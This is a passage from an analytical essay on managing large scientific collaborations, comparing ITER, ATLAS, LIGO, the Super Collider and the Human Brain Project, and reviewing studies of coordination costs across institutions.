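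ITER installed the seventh module on 25 and 26 November 2026. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) describes how more than 100 people, working in three shifts, lowered it between two modules already in place, with as little as 48 millimetres to spare at the side. World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026) reports that Europe has delivered its last vessel sector. ITER expects to install the final two modules in the first half of 2027, and it cannot weld the sectors into a sealed chamber until they are in place. That welding, which the distorted edges prevented, will be a better test of the quality reforms than the lifts have been.

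### Ahead of a later schedule

ITER's own performance figures differ by a trivial amount. Becoulet's slides give a schedule performance index (SPI) of 0.99 and a cost performance index (CPI) of 1.14 for 2024. In November 2025, the Council announced that both indices had been above 1.0 for 2024 and 2025. Becoulet may have used provisional figures, or the Council may have combined the two years.

The choice of baseline makes a much larger difference. Crews first installed one module in May 2022 and later had to take it out for repairs. They were due to reinstall it in July 2025 and did so early, so it counted as ahead of schedule despite going in three years after the first installation. Under the 2016 baseline, everything needed for a first plasma should have been ready by the end of 2025. Against that plan, the SPI would still be below 1 in December 2026, because two of the nine modules are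 not yet in place.

Costs can also rise while the CPI remains good. *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market* (Feore, 2026) reports that the European Court of Auditors put Europe's share of the cost at €25.8 billion in October 2025, an increase of €4.2 billion. The Council announced its favourable CPI a month later. The CPI compares spending with Baseline 2024, so it excludes any extra cost that the members accepted when they adopted that baseline. It may also exclude some of the agencies' overruns. ITER's central cost estimate in 2016 left out the agencies' work because each agency controls its own costs, and Becoulet's slides do not show whether the CPI includes that work.

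Even the total cost is uncertain. The trade news service NucNet puts the whole project at €22 billion, less than the auditors' figure for Europe alone, so the two figures must cover different costs.

Some of the improvement does not depend on the baseline. The first module took 18 months to assemble. ITER's *Sector module lift* reports that the one installed in April 2025 took 7.4 months and a later one took 5.5. Crews installed seven modules in less than 20 months, or about one every three months. ITER attributes the faster pace to a learning curve that is appearing sooner than it expected. Better management may have helped crews learn faster, but crews usually speed up when they repeat a task. By late 2026, they also no longer had to wait for any of the large core components.

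### Regulation, novelty, contracts and politics

Nuclear regulation has probably delayed ITER. Becoulet lists it among the causes of the new baseline, and ITER now plans to license the machine in stages. In June 2026 the Council welcomed the French regulator's decision to exempt the vacuum vessel from the law on pressure equipment, which will save time and money. The same decision several years earlier would presumably have saved more. But regulation did not cause the distorted welds or corroded pipes, which ITER would have had to repair under any rules.

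Novelty is a stronger explanation, because nobody had built these components at this size before, but ITER's members successfully made magnets that were equally unfamiliar. Before ITER, the world produced about 20 tonnes of niobium-tin superconductor a year. By 2016, two American companies together were making 120 tonnes a year. Nearly every member helped make ITER's superconductor, using common production standards, quality checks and tests. Six of the seven agencies then helped produce the 19 largest coils of one type, including a spare, and all 19 had reached the site by the end of 2023.

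One module of the central magnet was damaged during testing and, after repair, now serves as a spare. Still, the magnets show that seven agencies can make new technology that fits together when they agree in detail on how to make and test it. The difference between the magnets and the vessel is some of the best evidence on ITER's management, because both were built under the same Council, agencies and treaty. This evidence is not conclusive, because a coil and a welded steel chamber pose different engineering problems.

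An agency that orders a component from a company cannot change the design without reopening the contract, which makes late changes expensive. ITER revised its assembly contracts in 2023 to improve performance and reduce indirect costs, and assembly later became faster. But ITER also repaired the components, reorganized and gained experience over the same period, so nobody can tell how much the revised contracts contributed.

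Politics affected the project's funding, contracts and appointments. The US administration capped its yearly contribution at $225 million but never asked Congress for that much. In 2014 it requested $150 million for the following year, and the head of the American project office warned that this amount would delay the project further. Members also divided contracts to suit their industries and expected posts for their nationals. Japan received the right to name the first director-general as compensation for losing the competition to host the reactor.

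But these arrangements also keep the members in the project. Any member except the European Union may withdraw after ten years, but it must still pay for the components it promised. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reports that Russia remains a member despite European sanctions. CERN ended its agreements with Russia, but ITER could not easily do the same, since Russia makes one of the large ring-shaped magnets and some of the ports for the vessel. The division of work makes ITER slower and more expensive, but the project might not have existed without it.

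Politics therefore partly caused the weak management, so the two are not separate explanations. Seven governments had designed the project so that the Council needed unanimity and the director-general lacked control over most of the money. A more capable director-general could work around these limits, as Bigot did with the Executive Project Board, but could not remove them.

### Why ATLAS had less trouble

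ATLAS had far more members than ITER and no way to enforce their promises in court, yet it did no worse. A lack of central authority is therefore not enough to explain ITER's difficulties.

| | ATLAS | ITER |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 183 institutions | 7, each with a domestic agency |
| Promises to contribute | Unenforceable memorandum | About 140 formal Procurement Arrangements |
| Decisions in the highest body | Two-thirds majority | Unanimity, at least until 2013 |
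| Who is responsible for most parts | Universities and laboratories whose physicists use the detector | Government agencies that order from industry |
| Approximate cost | $1 billion | €22 billion |

One important difference is that a single government could block a decision in the ITER Council, whereas a single institution could not block one in ATLAS. Members also wanted different things from the two projects. The physicists who built the ATLAS calorimeter needed the whole detector to work because they planned to use its data. ITER's members also want the reactor to work, but they gain industrial experience from making a component even if it arrives late or needs repairs.

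ATLAS could also start operating with some parts missing when money ran short. ITER can postpone some of its equipment, but its vacuum vessel is useless without all nine sectors. ATLAS is also much cheaper and has no fusion reactor to license. These differences alone might explain most of the gap, and comparing only two projects cannot rule that out.

The clearest lesson for management is that designs benefit from open checking before anyone builds them. In ATLAS, open disputes between groups exposed flaws at that stage. ITER had formal specifications for every component, but its Council would not let most ITER staff read the 2013 assessment. ITER's open meeting on quality in 2023 was much closer to how ATLAS worked, but by then three defective sectors were already in France.

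## Changing the management as a project grows: LIGO, the Supercollider and the Human Brain Project

ITER's members strengthened its central management when construction was well under way. LIGO, the Superconducting Super Collider and the Human Brain Project also changed their management, at different stages of the work and with very different results. The first two are American physics projects that needed money from Congress in the same years, and several people worked on both.

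### Three leaders, then one

The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) looks for gravitational waves, ripples in space-time that Einstein predicted in 1916. It has two detectors, one in Washington State and one in Louisiana, each with two four-kilometre arms in an L shape. A laser beam travels down each arm to a mirror and back. A passing wave stretches one arm and squeezes the other by as little as a thousandth of the diameter of a proton, which changes how the two beams combine when they return.

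LIGO grew out of two small research groups, at Caltech and MIT. In 1983 each group proposed building its own detector, but the US National Science Foundation (NSF) insisted on a joint project with a single design. Dietrich's *Realizing LIGO*, a history published by Caltech in 1998, describes the steering committee that followed. Ronald Drever of Caltech was an intuitive experimenter used to working alone. Rainer Weiss of MIT was more analytical and had worked on large projects. The chairman, Kip Thorne, was a theorist. They decided everything by consensus, slowly and with much argument, and NSF twice turned down applications to build the full-scale detectors.

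In 1986 an outside committee endorsed LIGO's science but called for a single leader who could make decisions without consensus. Rochus Vogt, a physicist and former provost of Caltech, took the job in 1987. Until then, according to one project member, whenever someone at Caltech or MIT wrote a working paper, someone at the other institution wrote a dissenting one. Vogt adopted Drever's optical design and type of laser, ended some of MIT's research and had both groups working on the same plan within a couple of years. NSF accepted the resulting proposal. Stan Whitcomb, a physicist who had left in 1985 because he thought the project could not happen under the old conditions, returned as deputy director in 1991.

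Vogt kept management lean and outsiders at a distance. He compared his approach to the Skunk Works, Lockheed's secretive aircraft development group. In his description, the funder throws money over a wall, and some years later the team knocks the wall down and delivers the machine. This had worked for aeroplanes, but LIGO's funder wanted to see what the team was doing.

Vogt and Drever also quarreled bitterly over whether to keep to the schedule or do more research. The Los Angeles Times article *Researchers Make Waves on Gravity Study Effort* (1993) reports that Vogt at one point locked Drever out of his office and cut off his access to computers. Caltech removed Drever from the project and later gave him a separate laboratory.

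Barry Barish, a Caltech particle physicist who sat on a committee overseeing LIGO, thought the quarrel distracted people from more serious trouble. In *Barry C. Barish* (Barish and Cohen, 1998), a series of interviews, he recalls a technical review in summer 1992 and a review of the project's organisation and costs in spring 1993, both of which he considered far harsher than any he had seen in particle physics. By early 1994 NSF had not released any construction money.

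### Five lost years

Caltech asked Barish to replace Vogt in February 1994. He took a month to decide, and had trouble finding out the state of the project. When he asked about the design and current costs, the staff gave him the 1989 proposal. Most of what they had learned since was in private filing cabinets or in their heads.

The laser was the clearest example of what the project had missed. LIGO still planned to use an argon gas laser, which had been the obvious choice in 1989. Every other gravitational-wave project had since moved to solid-state lasers, which were more stable and could reach higher power. LIGO could not simply switch later, because its mirror coatings were made for one colour of light. Vogt's choice of laser had settled an argument between two laboratories, and nobody had reconsidered that choice when the technology changed.

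The control system was harder to fix. LIGO's mirrors hang from wires so that a gravitational wave can move them, and magnets correct any other movement. There are 15 to 20 of these corrections, and each one disturbs the others. One engineer had designed much of the Caltech prototype's electronics using analogue circuits, which fix in advance how each correction affects the rest. Computers could have adjusted this as conditions changed. Barish put in digital controls where he could, but called the result a patchwork.

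Barish was describing his predecessor's project, so he may have overstated the contrast, but the two failed reviews and the withheld money are documented. They show that a strong leader can end a deadlock and still leave a project without the open criticism it needs. Under Vogt, LIGO's staff had very little debate, among themselves or with outsiders, of the kind that exposed design flaws in ATLAS.

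### A bridge and a laboratory

Barish organised construction in what he called an unimaginative way, as if he were building a bridge. Each person reported to a superior and had a defined task, a budget and a delivery date. He delegated much more than Vogt had, which required more managers. He brought in Gary Sanders, who had been project manager for one of the Super Collider's detectors.

The Senate had demanded changes too. In July 1994 a committee barred LIGO from spending its 1995 money until the National Science Board, which governs NSF, approved a new management plan. The board did so in November and raised the total budget to $365.4 million. AIP's *Good News for NSF's Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory* (1994) gives the breakdown:

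| Item | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Construction and related research approved earlier | 212.0 |
| Longer construction schedule, seven years instead of four | 36.6 |
| Additional staff | 16.0 |
| Extra contingency | 9.0 |
| Other increases, mostly for more sophisticated detectors | 23.1 |
| Commissioning and operation, 1997 to 2001 | 68.7 |

The additional staff therefore cost about 5 percent of the new construction budget. The longer schedule cost more than twice as much.

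Sanders told Dietrich that a builder must avoid being "too clever" and make what was promised, even after thinking of something better. This approach suited the steel tubes that enclose the laser beams. A contractor moved onto the Washington site in June 1996 and put up eight kilometres of tube in less than a year, then did the same in Louisiana.

But Barish made an exception to this rule for the instruments inside the tubes. He changed the laser, and with it the optics, years after the original design. He also promised that LIGO would work two and a half years after construction ended, because he expected the instruments to need long adjustment.

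Barish did not think the same organisation could build LIGO and then do research with it. He had seen separate managements for construction and for the scientific laboratory clash on the Super Collider, so at first he put one simple structure in charge and left the post of laboratory director empty. He then built up the research side gradually while construction continued, and the LIGO Laboratory began in 1997 with him as its director. In 1998 it was spending almost $8 million a year, a tenth as much as construction.

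Barish also set up the LIGO Scientific Collaboration in 1997. Under its charter, the LIGO Laboratory would operate the observatories, while the separate collaboration would pursue the science. Scientists at other institutions had little reason to join a project in which Caltech and MIT would always come first, so the collaboration had its own rules and elected its own officers. Every six months it compared each group's work with what the group had promised. By mid-1998 it had nearly 20 member institutions and about 200 scientists, including Drever.

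LIGO's first detectors ran for years without finding a gravitational wave. NSF then paid for much more sensitive detectors in the same tunnels, called Advanced LIGO, which detected a wave for the first time in September 2015. *Gravitational waves* (Hendry, 2016) traces it to two black holes that merged more than a billion light years away.

That was 21 years after Barish took over, which is too long to credit the discovery to one reorganisation. The reorganisation did get the money released, and AIP reports that the new team had met all its milestones by November 1994. But much else had to go right. Vogt had won the support of Congress and settled the basic design, and Whitcomb says that new technology "saved" the project. In a CERN Courier interview, Barish stresses that NSF had five directors over LIGO's life, all of them prominent scientists who understood why it was worth the risk. A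 less patient funder could easily have stopped after the first detectors found nothing.

### The Super Collider's growing bill

The Superconducting Super Collider was to collide protons in a circular tunnel 87 kilometres long, south of Dallas in Texas, at almost three times the energy planned for the LHC. The Universities Research Association (URA), a non-profit group of 79 universities, received the contract to build and run it in January 1989. Congress cancelled the project in October 1993, after the government had spent about $2 billion.

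The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, followed the Supercollider's costs closely. In *Superconducting Super Collider's Total Estimated Cost Will Exceed $11 Billion*, Rezendes (1993) told a House subcommittee in June 1993 how the estimated total had risen.

| Estimate or addition | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Estimate given to Congress in 1987 | 5.3 |
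| Estimate of January 1991 | 8.25 |
| Costs that the 1991 estimate left out | + 1.2 |
| Stretching construction by three years | + at least 1.6 |
| Total in June 1993 | more than 11 |

Nearly half of the difference between the first figure and the last came from two things other than overspending. The 1991 estimate left out some costs, including part of the cost of the detectors, because the Department of Energy expected other sources to pay them. The administration proposed the three-year delay because it wanted to spend less each year.

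Barish blames most of the earlier increase on the handover from the Berkeley group that produced the original design to the people who had to build the machine in Texas. The builders thought the design too risky and made it more conservative. Maury Tigner, who had led the design group, did not become director and left the project. The job went to Roy Schwitters, also a physicist, who recounts this in *Roy Schwitters*. *Tunnel Visions*, Physics Today's review of a history of the Supercollider, also lists the faulty transfer of expertise among the causes of the project's collapse.

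### Physicists and defence managers

URA had good scientists but no procedures for running a project of this size, and had to invent them during construction. Its contract required a system for controlling cost and schedule, but URA gave the system low priority. It began training its managers to use it only in May 1992 and produced the first monthly report that December. The reports were still inaccurate six months later.

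The auditors had to use the subcontractors' figures instead. GAO's *Super Collider Is Over Budget and Behind Schedule* (1993) reported that the main construction contractor was 19 percent behind schedule and 51 percent over the baseline cost, which corresponds to a cost performance index of about 0.66. If the trend continued, work budgeted at $1.25 billion would cost about $630 million more. The Department of Energy objected that it was too early to rely on trends and that it was changing the contracts to control costs. Its objection to the forecast was fair, but it had no reliable system for making a better one.

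URA was also slow to report cost increases. In July 1991 it signed two contracts to develop magnets that together exceeded the baseline by $117 million. It did not begin to record the increase until April 1993, because it hoped competition between suppliers would save the money later. Its records also showed a contingency of about $800 million, although it had identified likely cost increases of at least $600 million and more than four-fifths of the project remained.

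The Supercollider needed engineers quickly, and the end of the Cold War had left many in the defence industry looking for work. Riordan (2016), in *A bridge too far*, a historian's account of the project, describes how these engineers' methods clashed with the physicists'. They disagreed particularly over the lack of a control system, since large military projects already required one. In late 1990 the energy secretary, James Watkins, had Edward Siskin appointed as general manager to take control away from the physicists.

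On this point the defence managers were right, and the physicists had been careless. But Riordan argues that having defence managers in senior posts discouraged established physicists from moving to Texas, and the laboratory needed them to decide which compromises were scientifically acceptable. The two sides could work together. John Rees, a physicist from the Stanford accelerator laboratory, became project manager in 1992, cooperated well with Siskin and got the control system running. But by then Congress already thought the project was out of control.

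### Management or politics

Barish was angry with both the laboratory's director and the Department of Energy after the cancellation. He thought the space station's managers had done more to meet objections in Congress, where the station was at first in even more danger. He also blamed President Clinton for failing to secure a contribution from Japan.

The collider was severely short of foreign money. Its budget relied on $1.7 billion from other countries, but by December 1992 the project had received about $15 million of it. Riordan traces this to the Reagan administration's presentation of the collider as a way to restore American leadership, which other countries had little reason to pay for. In early 1993 Clinton's staff advised against asking Japan's prime minister for $1 billion, partly because they cared more about Japanese aid to Russia.

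The project had also lost its political protection. In *Good-bye to the SSC*, Kevles links the influence of American physicists to their role in national security, which mattered less after the Cold War. Congress voted on the collider's funding every year and could call Schwitters to testify under oath. The House had supported construction by 331 votes to 92 in 1989, but support shrank as costs rose and scientists in other fields complained publicly.

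Rezendes's testimony contains the best evidence that good management alone could not have saved the collider. The laboratory calculated what would happen if the government never gave it more than $550 million a year, which is about what the president's budget proposed for 1995. It found that after 2000, overheads and inflation would consume most of the money, and the machine could not be finished as planned.

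The LHC also had a cost overrun and weak financial controls, but it survived because CERN could cut other programmes and delay the machine, and because CERN's member states did not vote every year on whether to cancel it. At the Supercollider in Texas, poor cost control gave opponents a reason to end a project that was already short of money and political support.

Riordan thinks the collider was too large for one country, and that a machine with half the energy, or a cheaper one at Fermilab near Chicago, would probably have survived. He estimates that starting a new laboratory in Texas added about $2 billion to the cost. His argument about cost is persuasive, but he concedes that Congress would never have given a project of that size to Fermilab without a competition between the states.

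### The revolt in the Human Brain Project

The Human Brain Project began in October 2013 with a plan for ten years of work and about €1 billion, roughly half of it from the European Union. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss university EPFL, conceived and led it. His best-known aim was to simulate an entire human brain on a supercomputer. The project was also supposed to build computing tools for other researchers. It adopted the simulation as an engineering target although neuroscientists disagreed about how much detail it would need and whether it would explain anything.

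The dispute came within a year, when the leaders' plan for the next phase removed research on cognition (how the brain produces thought and behaviour) from the core of the project. On 7 July 2014 more than 150 neuroscientists published an open letter to the European Commission, and hundreds more signed it later. The signatories called for an independent review of the science and the management, and threatened to boycott the project. Its leaders replied that this was mainly a computing project and that work on cognition could continue with separate funding.

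In March 2015, a mediation committee led by Wolfgang Marquardt, head of the Jülich research centre in Germany, largely sided with the critics. It found that Markram chaired the decision-making bodies and sat on the advisory boards to which he reported. The committee wanted the project to restore research on cognition and reduce EPFL's power. The project replaced its three-man executive committee, which included Markram, with a broader leadership. Katrin Amunts, a neuroscientist at Jülich, became its scientific director in 2016. The project shifted its emphasis to shared tools and data, which it brought together in a service called EBRAINS.

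The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 after spending about €600 million. By its own count, it produced more than 3,000 publications and 160 digital tools. It also produced detailed three-dimensional maps of the human brain, but it did not simulate a whole brain. Yves Frégnac, a neuroscientist who had taken part, complained that the results showed only parts of the brain.

The new governance restored the critics' field to the project and produced something other scientists could use. It is much harder to tell whether the new governance increased the project's output, because the goal changed along with the leaders. The original goal may also have been impossible to reach under any management.

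### Stage, standing or hindsight

One explanation for these results is that management has to suit the stage of the work. *The Limitations of the Conceptual Framework of the Heterogeneous Engineer* (Eggleton, 2018) describes a scale of technological uncertainty devised by the management researchers Aaron Shenhar and Dov Dvir. The scale runs from bridges, which use familiar technology in familiar ways, up to the Apollo programme, which had to develop its technology as it went along. Standard management methods assume a fixed budget and timetable, so they suit projects at the bottom of the scale.

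LIGO was among the least settled projects, but an organisation suited to building a bridge worked there because Barish applied it mainly to the parts that resembled a bridge. He let the detectors change and gave the research to a looser organisation. A single project can contain both a steel tube and an instrument that nobody yet knows how to build, so it is more useful to judge how settled each part is than to judge the project as a whole. The genome project made a similar change over time, when it concentrated its work once the methods were ready.

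This explanation is easy to misuse, because anyone can say after a success that the management style suited the project's stage. It is more convincing when someone said beforehand what the project needed at that stage. The 1986 committee said that LIGO needed a single leader to get started, and the project did start once it had one. NSF and the Senate demanded clearer responsibilities before releasing the construction money, and construction then went well. Both cases concern designing and building a machine, so they provide little evidence about how to organise the research that followed.

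Others emphasize the scientific standing of leaders. Riordan contrasts the Super Collider with the LHC, where engineers ultimately reported to physicists, and Physics World notes that one physicist, Lyn Evans, managed the LHC project from 1993 until its completion in 2008. Scientists who will use a machine can judge which compromises are acceptable. But Vogt, Schwitters and Markram were all accomplished scientists too, so standing cannot explain why some of these projects did better than others. Experience of large projects may matter more. Barish and Sanders had worked on detectors for the failed Super Collider, and they used what they learned there at LIGO.

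Hindsight makes all of this harder to judge. URA's *Board of Trustees*, a page of biographies, credits Barish's strong management structure with leading to LIGO's success. If the black holes had merged too far away to detect, or NSF had withdrawn its support in 2010, the same structure might now be an example of expensive bureaucracy. Vogt said Barish's appointment "doesn't make him right and me wrong" and showed only that the politics of science had changed.

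Accounts from before the discovery are less open to this bias. *Growing Pains*, a sociological study of LIGO's reorganisations, left open whether the science had been ready for so much routine. In 1998 Thorne already considered the move to big science a success. Barish was more cautious that year, saying that people praised LIGO for being on budget and on schedule, but that this meant nothing yet because the hard part was making the detectors work.

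## What coordination costs across institutions

LIGO, the Supercollider and the Human Brain Project differed in too many ways to show how much each additional institution hinders a project. Larger samples are better for this, but most of the research covers much smaller collaborations, typically a few professors and their students at two or more universities.

Some of the problems of working across universities have little to do with distance and could arise between two universities on the same street. Cummings and Kiesler (2011), in *Organization Theory and New Ways of Working in Science*, describe a project in which accounting rules and legal barriers prevented researchers from moving equipment from one university to another where they needed it. Partners may also have different teaching calendars or patent rules. In 2025, the National Academies found similar complaints, including difficulty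 adding an outsider to a messaging system and obstacles to sending a partner money or data. Two laboratories of one company might have few of these problems, even on different continents.

### Sixty-two projects, then 491

Organisational researchers Jonathon Cummings and Sara Kiesler began by comparing 62 collaborations that NSF supported in 1998 and 1999 by the number of disciplines and universities among their principal investigators, the scientists responsible for a grant. According to the abstract in NESCent's list, projects with more disciplines reported as many positive outcomes as the others, but projects with more universities reported fewer and were significantly less well coordinated. Bringing distant researchers together in person reduced this disadvantage only slightly.

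The 62 projects had more difficulty working across universities than across disciplines. This is surprising, because a biologist and a computer scientist have to learn each other's vocabulary, while two biologists at different universities already share one. But the sample is small, and all the projects came from a single funding programme.

In *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*, Cummings and Kiesler (2007) examined 491 NSF projects, eight times as many as the first study. They looked at what the investigators did to coordinate their work, and at outcomes such as new knowledge, new tools and trained students. Dividing responsibility for tasks and passing knowledge between investigators stood out as predictors of good outcomes. Projects with more universities did less to coordinate and had fewer outcomes.

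Coordination costs appear in the data as less coordination, probably because each meeting or exchange takes more effort when the participants work for different universities, so they have fewer of them. The project then produces fewer results instead of spending more hours on coordination.

Cummings and Kiesler used a mediation analysis to test this. The method splits the difference between projects into a part that runs through coordination and a part that does not:

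total difference = direct difference + (a × b)

*a* is the change in coordination activities associated with one more university, and *b* is the change in outcomes associated with one more activity among projects with the same number of universities. In a hypothetical survey, each additional university is associated with 0.5 fewer activities, and each activity with 0.4 more outcomes. Reduced coordination then accounts for 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 fewer outcomes per additional university. If projects with one more university report 0.25 fewer outcomes in total, coordination explains four-fifths of the difference. In their actual data, Cummings and Kiesler found that insufficient coordination explained the negative relationship between additional universities and outcomes.

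If that is right, universities can work together without losing output, provided that they do the extra coordination. But a mediation analysis can give the same result whether or not coordination causes the outcomes. Investigators whose experiment is working meet more often because they have results to discuss, and those whose experiment has failed may stop calling each other. Able and conscientious investigators may also coordinate better and produce more. Any of these would make *b*, the estimated effect of coordination on outcomes, too large. The bias could also run the other way, since investigators sometimes hold extra meetings to save a project in trouble. Surveys of this kind also rely on self-reports, which can be inaccurate.

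The way NSF chose the projects may matter too. Cummings (2018), in *Science Policy Research Report*, a review of research on team size, cites one round of grant decisions in which panels tended to fund proposals with more people and more universities over others that reviewers had rated equally good in advance. If panels give credit for extra universities, they will fund some weaker multi-university proposals that they would have rejected from a single university. Multi-university projects would then produce less on average even if coordination did not reduce their output.

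Cummings sorts studies by how well they support conclusions about cause and effect, and puts both of his own surveys in the weakest of three categories. The surveys are good evidence that projects with more universities coordinated less and reported less output, but only suggestive evidence that better coordination would have closed the gap.

### Counting the links

Part of the cost of adding institutions is simple arithmetic. If every group has to deal directly with every other, *n* groups form

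n(n − 1) ÷ 2

pairs. Each group has n − 1 partners, and multiplying by n counts every pair twice, hence the division by two. This gives the 120 pairs among the sixteen genome centres and the 10 among the five largest. Cummings describes this growth as exponential, but it is quadratic, which is slower: doubling the number of groups roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

Suppose each pair of centres in a collaboration needs an hour-long call every month. With five centres, each would spend 4 hours a month on calls, and with sixteen, each would spend 15. If a central office called each of the sixteen separately instead, each centre would spend one hour a month and the office would spend 16.

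How much work a central office saves depends on what the groups need to tell each other. The office can easily collect delivery dates or announce a common data format. It is much less useful when two groups have to work out why their parts don't fit, because its staff have to understand both parts well enough to relay the discussion. Decisions that need the office can also be delayed when its staff are busy.

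One person can link collaborators at different institutions. In *What Makes Collaborations across a Distance Succeed?*, Schunn, Crowley and Okada describe one of the earliest collaborations in cognitive science, between Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw. Simon was in Pittsburgh, while Newell and Shaw worked for the RAND Corporation in California. Simon and Shaw seldom spoke, and Newell relayed ideas between them, running up telephone bills of $200 a month. Shaw was so quiet in person that Newell thought the work would probably have failed if all three had been in one place.

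The formula gives the largest number of links a project could need, and most projects need far fewer. The 183 institutions in ATLAS form 16,653 pairs, but an institute that builds electronics for the calorimeter has nothing to discuss with most of the others. Dividing responsibility predicted good outcomes in the survey of 491 projects, perhaps because investigators who agree on who does what need to consult fewer people about each task. But the division has to suit the work. ITER's members divided the vacuum vessel partly to suit their industries, which created joints between sectors that then had to be made to fit.

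### Larger groups and diminishing returns

In Cummings's review of research on team size, studies of dozens or hundreds of teams mostly found that larger teams work together less well, with fewer meetings and more misunderstandings. But studies of thousands or millions of teams mostly found that larger teams produce more papers, patents and citations. No study in the review found that larger teams produced less overall.

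These results are compatible. A team of ten should produce more than a team of five because it has twice as many people. A funder with a fixed budget needs to know how much each additional person contributes, which many counts of total output do not measure. The large studies also use only publication records, so they rarely measure how people work together and cannot show what larger teams lose to coordination.

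In *Group Heterogeneity Increases the Risks of Large Group Size* (2013), Cummings, Kiesler and two colleagues followed 549 research groups and counted each group's publications and citations before its project began and again five to nine years later. Larger groups were more productive, but each additional member added less when the group included more disciplines or institutions.

A simple model shows what such an interaction means:

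output = a + (b × size) + (c × institutions) − (d × size × institutions)

Each new member adds *b* − (*d* × institutions) papers. With invented values of 1 paper for *b* and 0.15 for *d*, a new member adds 0.85 papers to a group at one institution and 0.4 papers to a group spread over four. The larger group still publishes more, but it uses its people less efficiently.

This study deserves more weight than the two surveys because it counts publications instead of asking investigators how things went, and it uses earlier counts to adjust for some groups being more productive to begin with. Cummings rates it as moderate evidence about cause and effect. The study also qualifies the result from the 62 projects, in which mixing disciplines appeared harmless. Mixing disciplines may do little harm in a small group, where everyone can talk to everyone, and more in a large one. However, the two studies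 measured success differently, which could also explain the contrast.

Cummings applies the research to a programme officer with $1.5 million left, who can fund one team of 15 scientists or three teams of five. If the members can work fairly independently, he expects the team of 15 to publish more, because it can divide the labour. If they have to combine different disciplines, institutions or tasks, he favours the three small teams. The small teams also have fewer links to maintain, with 30 pairs of people in total compared with 105 in the team of 15. His advice is sensible, but no study has compared these two choices directly. The typical science team in the research he reviewed had between 2 and about 15 members, so its numbers are not a reliable guide to a collaboration the size of ATLAS.

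### Dispersed teams that do well

Publication records give a more favourable picture of work across universities. *Multi-University Research Teams* (Jones, Wuchty and Uzzi, 2008) examined 4.2 million papers from 662 American universities. Between 1975 and 2005, the share of science and engineering papers with authors at more than one of these universities quadrupled to 32.8 percent.

They then compared papers from two universities with team papers from one, allowing for subfield, year and team size. In science and engineering, 32.7 percent of single-university papers received above-average citations, and the share was 2.9 percentage points higher for two-university papers. In the social sciences, the difference was 5.8 points.

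The benefit of collaborating across universities depended heavily on which ones took part. For researchers at the top 5 percent of universities, working with a colleague at another top university rather than their own raised the chance of above-average citations in science and engineering by 6.2 percentage points, from a baseline of 37.2 percent. Among the bottom 80 percent, working with a similar university slightly lowered that chance. When a strong university worked with a weaker one, the result was usually closer to the stronger one's normal record.

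Jones and colleagues suggest that their findings may challenge the idea that working in one place gives a decisive advantage, but their sample contains only published papers. If partners stop working together and publish nothing, their project counts as a poor outcome in a survey of grants but is missing from a count of citations. Collaborations between universities could easily fail more often and still produce better papers when they succeed. Authors at two universities also have colleagues at both who know their work and may cite it.

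Research that includes the failures is therefore especially valuable. *Fast Success and Slow Failure* (Mors and Waguespack, 2021) studies the Internet Engineering Task Force, an open community that writes technical standards for the internet. Anyone can submit a draft, and the records show when authors revised each draft and whether the Task Force published it. Drafts expire after 180 days without a revision. The sample is 5,250 drafts with at least two authors, first submitted between 1995 and 2003.

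For each draft, Mors and Waguespack calculated the share of author pairs who worked for different organisations and the share who were more than 2,500 miles apart. The table gives their estimates for drafts at the two extremes, adjusted for the number and experience of the authors, the subject and several other differences.

| Authors | Chance of publication | Days to publication | Days until abandoned |
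|---|---|---|---|
| All in one organisation | 15.3 percent | 671 | 390 |
| All in different organisations | 20.9 percent | 561 | 423 |
| None more than 2,500 miles apart | 18.2 percent | 616 | 404 |
| All more than 2,500 miles apart | 22.1 percent | 564 | 429 |

Dispersed teams published more often and faster, but took longer to abandon drafts that failed. Mors and Waguespack think this is because people choose distant partners only for ideas they already consider promising, and then invest more at the start, which makes it harder to give up. Dispersed teams' drafts were in fact longer at each stage. Coauthors who cannot meet may also find it difficult to agree to stop.

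Slow failure uses up time that the team could have spent on something else. If a team works on one project after another for *T* days, it can expect

T × p ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

successes, where *p* is the chance of success, *s* the days a success takes and *f* the days a failure takes. Over 10,000 days, the distant teams in the table would publish about 4.8 drafts and the others about 4.1. That is an advantage of 17 percent, compared with more than 20 percent if one looks only at the chance of publication. The penalty is modest here because failures take only 25 days longer. It would be far larger in a field where a failing project can continue for years.

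Mors and Waguespack found that technical documents were less likely to be published when they had more pairs of authors who were both far apart and in different organisations. These documents are easy to write at a distance because the work doesn't require sharing a laboratory, moving equipment or building parts that have to fit together. The results therefore probably understate the difficulties of dispersed collaboration in experimental science.

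Schunn and colleagues found a similar pattern among scientists. They surveyed scientists with papers at a cognitive science conference in 1995 and asked three years later whether the work had appeared as a journal article or book chapter. The distant collaborations had published more often, but only 12 distant and 34 local collaborations replied to the second survey. The successful distant collaborations also depended on frequent meetings in person. Schunn and colleagues suggest the same explanation, that only a very good idea makes a distant collaboration worth starting.

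Companies probably select this way too. *Expertise and Collaboration in the Geographically Dispersed Organization* uses records of 493 projects at a professional services firm to argue that managers avoid bringing in someone from another site unless the customer's needs require it, and that dispersed projects earn more when the expertise matches the job.

These studies show that projects can succeed when their members work far apart and for different employers, but they do not show that a funder can improve an ordinary project by adding a distant partner. NSF's projects may have done worse because some investigators added universities to win the grant. A partner is more likely to be worth the extra coordination if the research requires it than if it was added to strengthen the application.

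Coordination may also be easier between familiar partners. Cummings and Kiesler found in a 2008 follow-up that having worked together before reduced the barriers to collaboration. In the Task Force, teams whose members had written together before were more likely to publish and took less time to do so.

### Size, hierarchy and new ideas

As groups grow, they usually become more formal. Walsh and Lee (2015), in *The bureaucratization of science*, used a survey of scientific projects to measure bureaucracy, including the division of labour, standard procedures, hierarchy and the delegation of decisions. Larger projects had more bureaucratic structure, but the effect of each extra person declined with size, so going from 5 people to 10 changes a group more than going from 50 to 55. The interdependence of tasks and the mix of disciplines had separate effects, so two groups of the same size may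 need quite different amounts of structure.

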